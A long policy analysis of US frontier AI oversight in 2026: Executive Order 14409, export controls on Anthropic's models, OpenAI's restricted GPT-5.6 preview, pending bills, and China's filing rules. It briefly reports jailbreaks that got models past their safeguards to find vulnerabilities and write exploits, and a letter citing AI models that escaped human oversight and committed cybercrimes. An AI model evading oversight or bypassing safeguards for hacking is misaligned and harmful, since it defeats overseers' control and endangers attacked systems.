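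Wiles still wanted the government to act. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) groups her with Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who saw Mythos as a national security emergency. David Sacks led the other side. He had left his job as Trump's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired a presidential council on science and technology. Sacks argued that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, so the government should strengthen American computer systems instead of constraining American companies.

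Kahn cites a Washington Post report that the Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep leading the tests, while the intelligence agencies wanted to lead them instead. CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to the security agencies' classified information or advanced hacking expertise.

Some of Trump's supporters wanted stricter rules than either faction proposed. Steve Bannon and more than 60 others signed a letter urging Trump to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, 79% favoured government testing before release, and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. These majorities may be overstated, because the institute campaigns for such rules and asked about them without mentioning any drawbacks.

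The draft that officials prepared for Trump was much milder. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the leaked text. It would have let developers choose to give the government access to certain models for up to 90 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and it already disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* describes the 90-day review as mandatory, but the leaked text contradicts this.

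Some industry officials wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quoted a technology industry source who wondered whether the 90-day period would stop companies from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own safety tests.

### The cancelled signing

Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 in front of technology executives, but he called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he said he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of that lead. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) quotes his remarks more fully, including his comment that the order "could have been a blocker".

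Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had each spoken to Trump over the previous day. Musk's xAI and Zuckerberg's Meta were both developing advanced models, so they had a business interest in avoiding delays. According to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*, they found allies among Vance's staff and at the National Economic Council, which Hassett ran. Sacks had reportedly indicated earlier that week that he would not oppose the order. But he then told Trump that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

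Sources also gave other reasons why Trump backed out. One told Axios that he "just hates regulation" and that the order was something "doomers wanted". Some of Nextgov's sources said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Their absence might explain a postponement, but not why the text changed afterwards. A general dislike of regulation probably influenced Trump, but it can't have been decisive, because he signed almost the same document less than two weeks later.

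### What had changed by June 2

Trump signed the final order in private. Apart from minor wording, it differs from the leaked draft in two ways. It gives the government up to 30 days of access instead of 90, and it tells the lead agencies to consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, instead of consulting the director directly. Nobody has publicly explained the second change, but Commerce had been fighting to keep its role in testing, and the new wording gives its secretary a formal place in the process.

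Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) concludes that the core of the draft, including classified government review, "survived intact". Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who now works for BGR, thought that Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war".

In a post quoted by NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a commentary on LessWrong, also favors the shorter period, noting that 90 days is longer than a product cycle, so a developer could have had its next model ready before the government finished reviewing the last one.

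The new text dealt with only one of the objections that Sacks had reportedly raised with Trump, which was delay. Its disclaimer was the same as before, so it added no safeguard against voluntary review becoming compulsory. Sacks also wrote that participants in the discussions had agreed to cover only models that were a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not every new version of an existing model. The order contains no such limit, and its scope depends on where officials set a classified threshold.

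### How the review works

The rules are in section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up the review, in consultation with several other offices. The three agencies finished in early August.

Section 3(a) requires a classified set of tests for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the "determination" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but the wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether this means setting the threshold or classifying each model. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*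 (2026), reads it as both, and objects that the agency that writes the standard will also be the only one to judge whether a model meets it. The federation suggests bringing in research centres that already do secret work for the Defense Department, which could catch the NSA's mistakes without publishing the tests.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, as it did for CAISI's private benchmarks, but keeping the threshold secret is harder to justify. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, Latham & Watkins advises developers of models with strong cyber abilities to expect that they will need to ask the government whether their models are covered. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers only "as appropriate" and creates no right that a company could enforce in court.

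Section 3(b) describes what developers can volunteer to do. They can ask whether a model they are still developing is covered. If it is, they can give the government access to it, with protections for their trade secrets, for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so they can use it to defend important systems.

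The 30 days therefore end when the first outside organisations get the model, which may be long before the public does. Many news reports do not make this distinction clear. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, describes a review of up to 30 days before models "are released", and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) refers to previews before release to the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the sequence correctly.

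If a developer plans to give a covered model to banks and software companies on September 1, government testers could have it from August 2. The banks and software companies would then use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The public would get it later, on a date the order leaves to the developer. Mythos had already been with its partners for eight weeks when Trump signed the order. The total wait before a public release could therefore be much longer than 30 days, but most of it would be time with partners, which Anthropic, at least, had chosen to allow before the order existed.

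The choice of partners may matter as much as the length of the review. A company with early access to a model like Mythos can fix its software before its competitors can, and the order contains no criteria for choosing partners. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish selection criteria.

### The clause on licensing

In section 3(c), Trump stated that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The clause prevents officials from claiming that section 3 gives them the power to license models, but it does not take away their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Sacks therefore overstated the order's effect when he wrote that it "expressly forbids" such a regime. Whether a president could use those other powers to impose licensing without Congress is a separate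 legal question.

Companies may also find it hard to decline the review. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that the pressure will come through federal contracts. An agency buying AI could rate bidders higher if they had taken part in the review, and later accept only those bidders. FedRAMP, the system for checking cloud services, which OpenAI had complained about in 2025, began as guidance to agencies, became a practical condition of selling to them, and then became law. Companies had also just seen the Pentagon label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models. Within days of the signing, OpenAI promised to comply.

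Others with different politics reached a similar conclusion. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) welcomes the rejection of licensing but warns that the review could become de facto gatekeeping that favours established companies. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* treats the disclaimer as a joke and calls the order a mandatory licensing requirement in all but name. This overstates the text as of June 2, since a developer could lawfully refuse to take part and release its model anyway, but it was more accurate as a prediction of how officials might behave.

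### A test of capability, with no case for safety

The government would learn from the review how good a model is at hacking, but not whether it is safe to release, and the order does not call for developers to argue that it is. In Buhl and colleagues' terms for safety cases, the NSA would produce one kind of evidence, but there would be no agreed level of acceptable risk and no argument connecting the evidence to it. Tillipman compares the designation to a risk label and warns against mistaking it for a seal of approval.

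The result could support an argument from inability for a model below the threshold, but the case for a covered model would have to rest on its safeguards. Developers may well test those safeguards, and the government's testers may too, but section 3 does not require either group to do so. It also covers only cyber capabilities. A security practitioner quoted in SC Media's *Trump executive order on AI calls for voluntary 30-day review period* thought 30 days were enough to assess known categories of risk such as biological weapons and hacking, but the benchmark that Trump ordered does not cover biological weapons.

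The order also doesn't specify what should happen if a model turns out to be extremely dangerous. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, before the cancelled signing, that the drafters had postponed that question. A covered model goes to trusted partners, and elsewhere in the order Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate. He also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to find flaws and distribute the fixes. These measures are meant to give defenders a head start, which makes sense if attackers will soon have similar models whatever Washington does, as both Sacks and Anthropic expected.

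Even measuring capability may be difficult. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos scored close to the maximum on most of their existing hacking tests, so those tests could no longer measure how much better it was. They turned to searching real software for unknown flaws, partly because a model cannot have memorised flaws that nobody has found. The NSA would also have to keep making its benchmark harder as models approach the maximum score.

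Biden's reporting duty was compulsory, but officials would have received only the results of tests that companies had chosen to run. Under Trump's order, participation is voluntary, but government experts can themselves test the models of companies that take part. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline, if the threshold covers too few models, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) nonetheless argues that a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities is a firmer basis for reviewing models than Biden's order, and that a compulsory system would need the same benchmark.

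### What the race argument changed

Fear of losing the lead to China delayed the order by twelve days and very probably shortened the government's access by 60 days, but it did not prevent the review. Even the industry officials who wanted a 14-day period accepted some government access, and Anthropic and OpenAI supported the draft that allowed 90 days.

The argument also had little effect on the legal form of the final order, at least in the last two weeks. The draft that Trump rejected already made the review voluntary and contained the clause on licensing word for word. According to Görgen, officials had rewritten the draft before May 21 to rule out mandatory licensing, and Sacks was still worried. So pressure from Sacks and his allies may have settled the legal form earlier. It is hard to tell how much of that pressure came from concern about China, since Sacks also opposed regulation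 on other grounds, and Wiles had rejected Hassett's FDA comparison without mentioning China.

This was a fairly good argument for a shorter review. If Sacks was right that rivals would have similar abilities within six months, a 90-day review could have used up half of that time. The banks and software companies would have received the model only after the review, so a long one could have left them less time to fix their systems before attackers caught up. Trump did not make this point on May 21, but it is a stronger reason for haste than the general claim that any review would help China.

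The same expectation about rivals was also a reason to test American models early, as the AI Action Plan had argued in 2025. Anthropic had argued similarly in April that the new abilities gave the United States another reason to keep a decisive lead, and that governments had an essential role in assessing the risks. In 2025 politicians had mostly used the race to argue for leaving developers alone. By June 2026 it was an argument both for leaving them alone and for reviewing their models, and the evidence from Mythos had persuaded enough officials that some review was necessary.

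In the reported objections to either version, no one questioned whether a model can be proved safe. Hassett had spoken as if such proof were possible, but the order did not require it. That left officials with no standard for refusing a release, and the order gave them no new power to refuse one. They still used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw a model before the end of June.

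## Government control over releases, June to December 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which included a clause disclaiming any licensing requirement. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, and the company withdrew them from every customer. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its next model to customers the government had cleared. By December, members of Congress had written three bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

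### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release.

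Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a licence to export or re-export the models, or to transfer them within the country, with penalties for not complying. The requirement covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

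Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because the order banning foreign access took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in Boston as an export, so Anthropic had to know the nationality of everyone who used the models. A payment card or an internet address may show roughly where a customer is, but not their nationality.

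Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 law as the directive's most likely legal basis. The law lets Commerce privately inform a company that it needs an export licence. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese buyers, but never one this broad. In May 2025 it had announced the end of Biden's main AI export rule, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation".

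The government did not publish the letter, and Anthropic complained that it gave no specific details of the danger. Officials had acted after learning that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. It reported that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If so, the controls did not keep this ability from anyone, including China, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. The company also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

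The administration official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This reason would justify a delay even if nobody had found a jailbreak. In his June order, Trump had tried to arrange a similar head start for defenders on a voluntary basis.

Anthropic objected most strongly to the standard that Lutnick seemed to be applying. It suspected that no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is a version of the assurance doubt, raised by a developer against the government. Lutnick had kept the model off the market over an imperfect safeguard, as a strict regulator might, but he eventually accepted a repair. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller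 AI system that detects dangerous requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

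Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. This went further than the June order, which does not require anyone to test safeguards.

The company also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do to use it, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. Governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, as Anthropic pointed out, and Lutnick made his decision without one.

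Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law. In 2025 it had gone no further than suggesting mandatory testing.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of science policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

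OpenAI complied, and on June 26 it offered the model to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared the names of customers with officials, who gave feedback.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called this a short-term step and said that such a process should not "become the long-term default". OpenAI had tested whether Sol, the strongest version, could attack the Firefox and Chromium browsers. The model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete one by itself, so OpenAI rated it below the top danger level on its own scale. Officials restricted GPT-5.6 before they had a settled standard for judging it, since they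 did not yet have the classified threshold that Trump had ordered.

Late on July 7, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light" after more testing by CAISI, and that OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks.

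A White House official disputed that the government approves releases. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

### The secret framework

The preview was supposed to be temporary because officials were still writing the procedures for voluntary review under the June order. They finished the procedures on August 1 but did not publish them. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House showed the procedures to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to ask for their release, arguing that secrecy favoured the largest companies.

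The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Even if the test questions have to stay secret, developers need to see the procedure to plan releases around it.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

In June 2026, some critics were already calling the new arrangements de facto licensing, meaning government control over release that works like pre-approval without a law establishing it. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, makes the fullest version of this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote. It argues that the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public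 can have it, although no single step created a licensing regime.

On this view, the export controls made later requests hard to refuse. Anthropic declined to pause its release and lost its products for more than two weeks, and OpenAI then agreed to a limit it disliked. The threat may not fully explain OpenAI's decision, since the company had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and Altman had met White House officials in early June. OpenAI might have accepted a staggered release anyway, but it would have had Anthropic's experience in mind.

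The centre-right Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a licence. Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's case against red tape as the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, made much the same point. Roytburg and Nolan quote his description of an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

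The White House's denial is narrowly correct, because no law required OpenAI to ask permission. But the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that developers knew they could face legal and financial retaliation if they released a model over the government's objections. The denial is much harder to reconcile with the Anthropic case, where the Commerce Department demanded a licence.

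I think the critics are mostly right about June and July, although neither case was full pre-approval. Lutnick's controls were compulsory, but he imposed them three days after the release. The government made its request to OpenAI before the release, but the company agreed to it. Still, a developer that had watched both cases would take a large risk by releasing a powerful model without first asking what officials thought.

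The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It worries mainly that officials would abuse this power. Under secret rules, for example, they could give the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. It wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies challenge restrictions in court.

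### Whether the limits helped Chinese rivals

Export controls give more reason for Trump's worry in May about losing the lead over China, because foreign customers who lose access to an American product can turn to a Chinese one. OpenAI made a related complaint that the limits on GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from "cyber defenders, and global partners who need them".

The immediate benefit to Chinese companies was probably small. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days and the GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days, and both models were available before Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in mid-July. A lasting loss of trust would be more serious. A foreign bank that lost Fable 5 without warning has a reason to keep a downloadable Chinese model as a backup, because American officials can't switch it off.

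Rivalry with other countries was also an argument for the restrictions. Roytburg and Nolan explain that the government wanted to keep advanced hacking abilities away from criminals and hostile states. This makes sense if American models can do things that Chinese ones can't, but the argument is weak for the flaws in Amazon's report if Anthropic is right that Kimi K2.7 could find them too.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

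In September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a superintelligence accord that Trump called "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, according to *Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, The Next Web, 2026).

Many safety groups wanted more than a pledge. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders about incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. They argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits.

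On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first official meeting, on October 15, it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The White House's account of the meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules.

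But the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, was to build a system through which developers would report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting requirement for the same companies almost 21 months earlier. That requirement had mostly covered training plans and test results, whereas the new system would cover actual incidents.

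The task force also set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This is close to one of the requests in the September letter, although hiring an auditor doesn't give anyone the power to refuse a release.

Trump's own statements were mixed. Reuters reported in early November that he did not mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Perhaps he was objecting to permanent rules, and saw pledges and task forces as arrangements he could loosen at any time.

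### Three bills to put the power into law

By the first week of December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim and colleagues compare. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before every release of an advanced model |
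| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

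MONITOR is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. It would keep a model off the market until officials approved it, whereas under FRONTIER officials would have to intervene to stop a release. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.

SAFE would give the government the most control over companies' internal work. The government would test models before developers used them internally and again before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people. CAISI could also limit how quickly a model's capabilities grew and require meaningful human oversight, which would let it ban fully automated AI research.

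The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would begin almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait given the pace of AI. The July version of FRONTIER would give the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write rules on developers' safety plans and on licensing the verification organisations, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). MONITOR's approvals would also depend on a new regulator and on verifiers able to do the work, so reviews would probably be slow to start even if the law passed quickly.

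*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July version of the bill relied heavily on the Under Secretary but established the post in a single line of its definitions. That version also gave the Commerce Secretary emergency power to suspend or restrict models, including those used only inside a company.

None of the December bills would override stronger state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting by frontier developers. Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-sponsor of the July version, had not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan said they were still talking. Of the December bills, only SAFE had a Republican sponsor, Maloy. The sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in January, when a new Congress would take office with Democrats in control.

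### How supporters answer the China objection

Supporters of these bills mostly answer the fear of losing to China by promising quick reviews. In comments on the July version of FRONTIER published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, said the bill showed "we can move fast and still get this right". Freedman wanted a competitive market of verifiers instead of detailed rules that would soon be outdated. The Alliance for a Better Future praised the bill for protecting Americans while preserving American leadership.

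Using several verifiers could prevent a queue at a single agency, which would partly answer the objection about delay, but neither group estimated how long a review would take. Competition could also make verifiers lenient if developers could choose their own, so the rigor of reviews would depend heavily on how strictly the Under Secretary licensed verifiers.

Anthropic argued differently in June, asking for strong regulation that would apply equally to every frontier developer and give people certainty about access to powerful models. Until the export controls, opponents of licensing could compare it with a market in which companies released models whenever they liked, but the realistic alternative then became restriction by a government letter sent on a Friday afternoon. A review with a fixed deadline and published criteria might well hold American companies back less.

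Neither argument works for SAFE's limits on the growth of capabilities, which would deliberately slow American companies. Supporters of those limits would have to show that the United States could safely slow down, or that China would slow down too. Anthropic hoped that its work with the government might become "the beginnings of a template for effective global coordination", but in December the three bills were still proposals for American law.

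## China's own release rules and what a review would cost the US lead

China began requiring companies to file public chatbots with the government in August 2023. When David Sacks defended the repeal of Biden's order in January 2025, he still took it as obvious that China would not restrain its own AI companies. Chinese developers kept gaining on American ones despite this requirement, and by one estimate they were about three months behind in December 2026. A 30-day review of American models would equal a third of that lead, but it wouldn't necessarily shorten the lead by that much, because a company can train its next model while officials test the previous one.

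### Who has to file

China has no single AI law, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* notes. Its most important rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Seven agencies, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them in July 2023.

The regulator's first draft, that April, was much stricter. According to a comparison by Tech Jack Solutions, the draft would have required every generative AI service to undergo a security assessment before launch, and training data to be "true and accurate". Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and several government research institutes were among those who commented on it. Three months later, the agencies limited the assessment to services with "public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilization", and asked companies only to take effective measures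 to improve their data. Chinese officials evidently worried about burdening their industry too.

In practice, the remaining category still covers most chatbots open to the Chinese public. The measures exempt research, internal use, and services not offered to the public within China. They set no test for publishing a model's weights. A company that builds a public chatbot in China from downloaded weights has to file the chatbot, but the model's developer can put the weights online for the rest of the world without filing under these measures.

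### What the regulator checks

Companies must file the algorithm with the national regulator and the service with the regulator's provincial office, a requirement that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

To file a service, a company first assesses its own model, then submits the assessment with its user agreement, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Provincial officials review the file and question the model themselves before the national regulator decides. A service that passes gets a filing number, which the company must display.

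China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in February 2024, in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, and a national standard based on that document took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks. Many are political, such as content that undermines "core socialist values". Others include discrimination, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields like medicine. The company draws 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The company's staff check 4,000 samples of the training data by hand, and 96% must pass.

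The committee also told companies to watch for models that could copy themselves or help someone write malware or make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for these dangers, so a model that gave politically acceptable answers could pass even if it was dangerously good at hacking.

The measures set no deadline for the regulator to decide on a service, though older rules allow 30 working days for the algorithm once the papers are complete. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in July 2024 that its model failed the first time for unclear reasons and passed the second time, and that the process took months. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and opened it to the public on August 31, but officials were still writing the rules for much of that time.

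China's regulator had cleared 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 435 applications had completed a simpler local registration, which is open to products that call a model already on file. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* adds 48 services for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert counts 72 more for March and April, bringing the total to 868. The regulator does not publish how many companies failed or gave up, so the pass rate cannot be calculated.

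### How far this is pre-approval

China's filing requirement for public chatbots is pre-approval in practice, because a company can't lawfully open its service to the public without a filing number. The Chinese term, however, means something closer to "filing for the record", and Digital Policy Alert classes the policy as a business registration requirement.

China's filing requirement falls far short of pre-approval for frontier models. DeepSeek could train R1, use it internally and publish the weights without completing a filing. The filing also hardly overlaps with Trump's voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, since China mainly examines the content that services show the public, while the American review measures how well a model can hack.

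In April 2026, China adopted new measures on human-like chatbots, which, like its earlier rules, concern services and their users. The measures take effect on July 15, according to Digital Policy Alert. Providers must assess safety and report to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins.

Some Chinese developers began to hold back dangerous capabilities on their own. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said this was the first time that they knew of that a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds (quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model*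 (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that Moonshot deliberately limited its new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Z.ai's precautions achieved little. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but British testers had also found few effective safeguards in the Chinese open-weight models they tried earlier that summer.

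The Chinese example therefore complicates both sides' arguments in Washington. A review of public services evidently hasn't stopped Chinese companies from catching up, but China exempted the activities that matter most in a race, including research and training, so its experience is a poor guide to the effects of a licence that covers them.

### How large the American lead is

The estimates differ by a factor of two or three, mainly because they measure different abilities.

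*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, had 368.

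The 93-day gap depends partly on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23. Counted from that date, China was only 52 days behind. But the lead inside the laboratories could be longer, because American companies may have had equally good models in private for some time before releasing them, as Raschka points out.

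Raschka compares open models with closed ones rather than China with the United States, but the two comparisons are similar because the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap in hacking is wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that Epoch AI builds from several cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

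Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a somewhat smaller gap in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the simulated attacks. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI regards the simulated-attack results as weaker evidence, and thinks it probably slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its methods to them.

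Epoch AI put the average US lead in general ability since January 2026 at four months. That spring, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind. The difference comes partly from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

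News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% by October. These figures show that the gap is narrowing, but they compare test scores, so they can't be used to calculate how much of the US lead a 30-day review would take up.

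### What a review would take out of it

The May 2026 draft order that Trump rejected would have allowed the government 90 days with a model, and the order he signed allows 30. The simplest way to estimate how much of the US lead a review would use up is to divide each period by the length of the lead.

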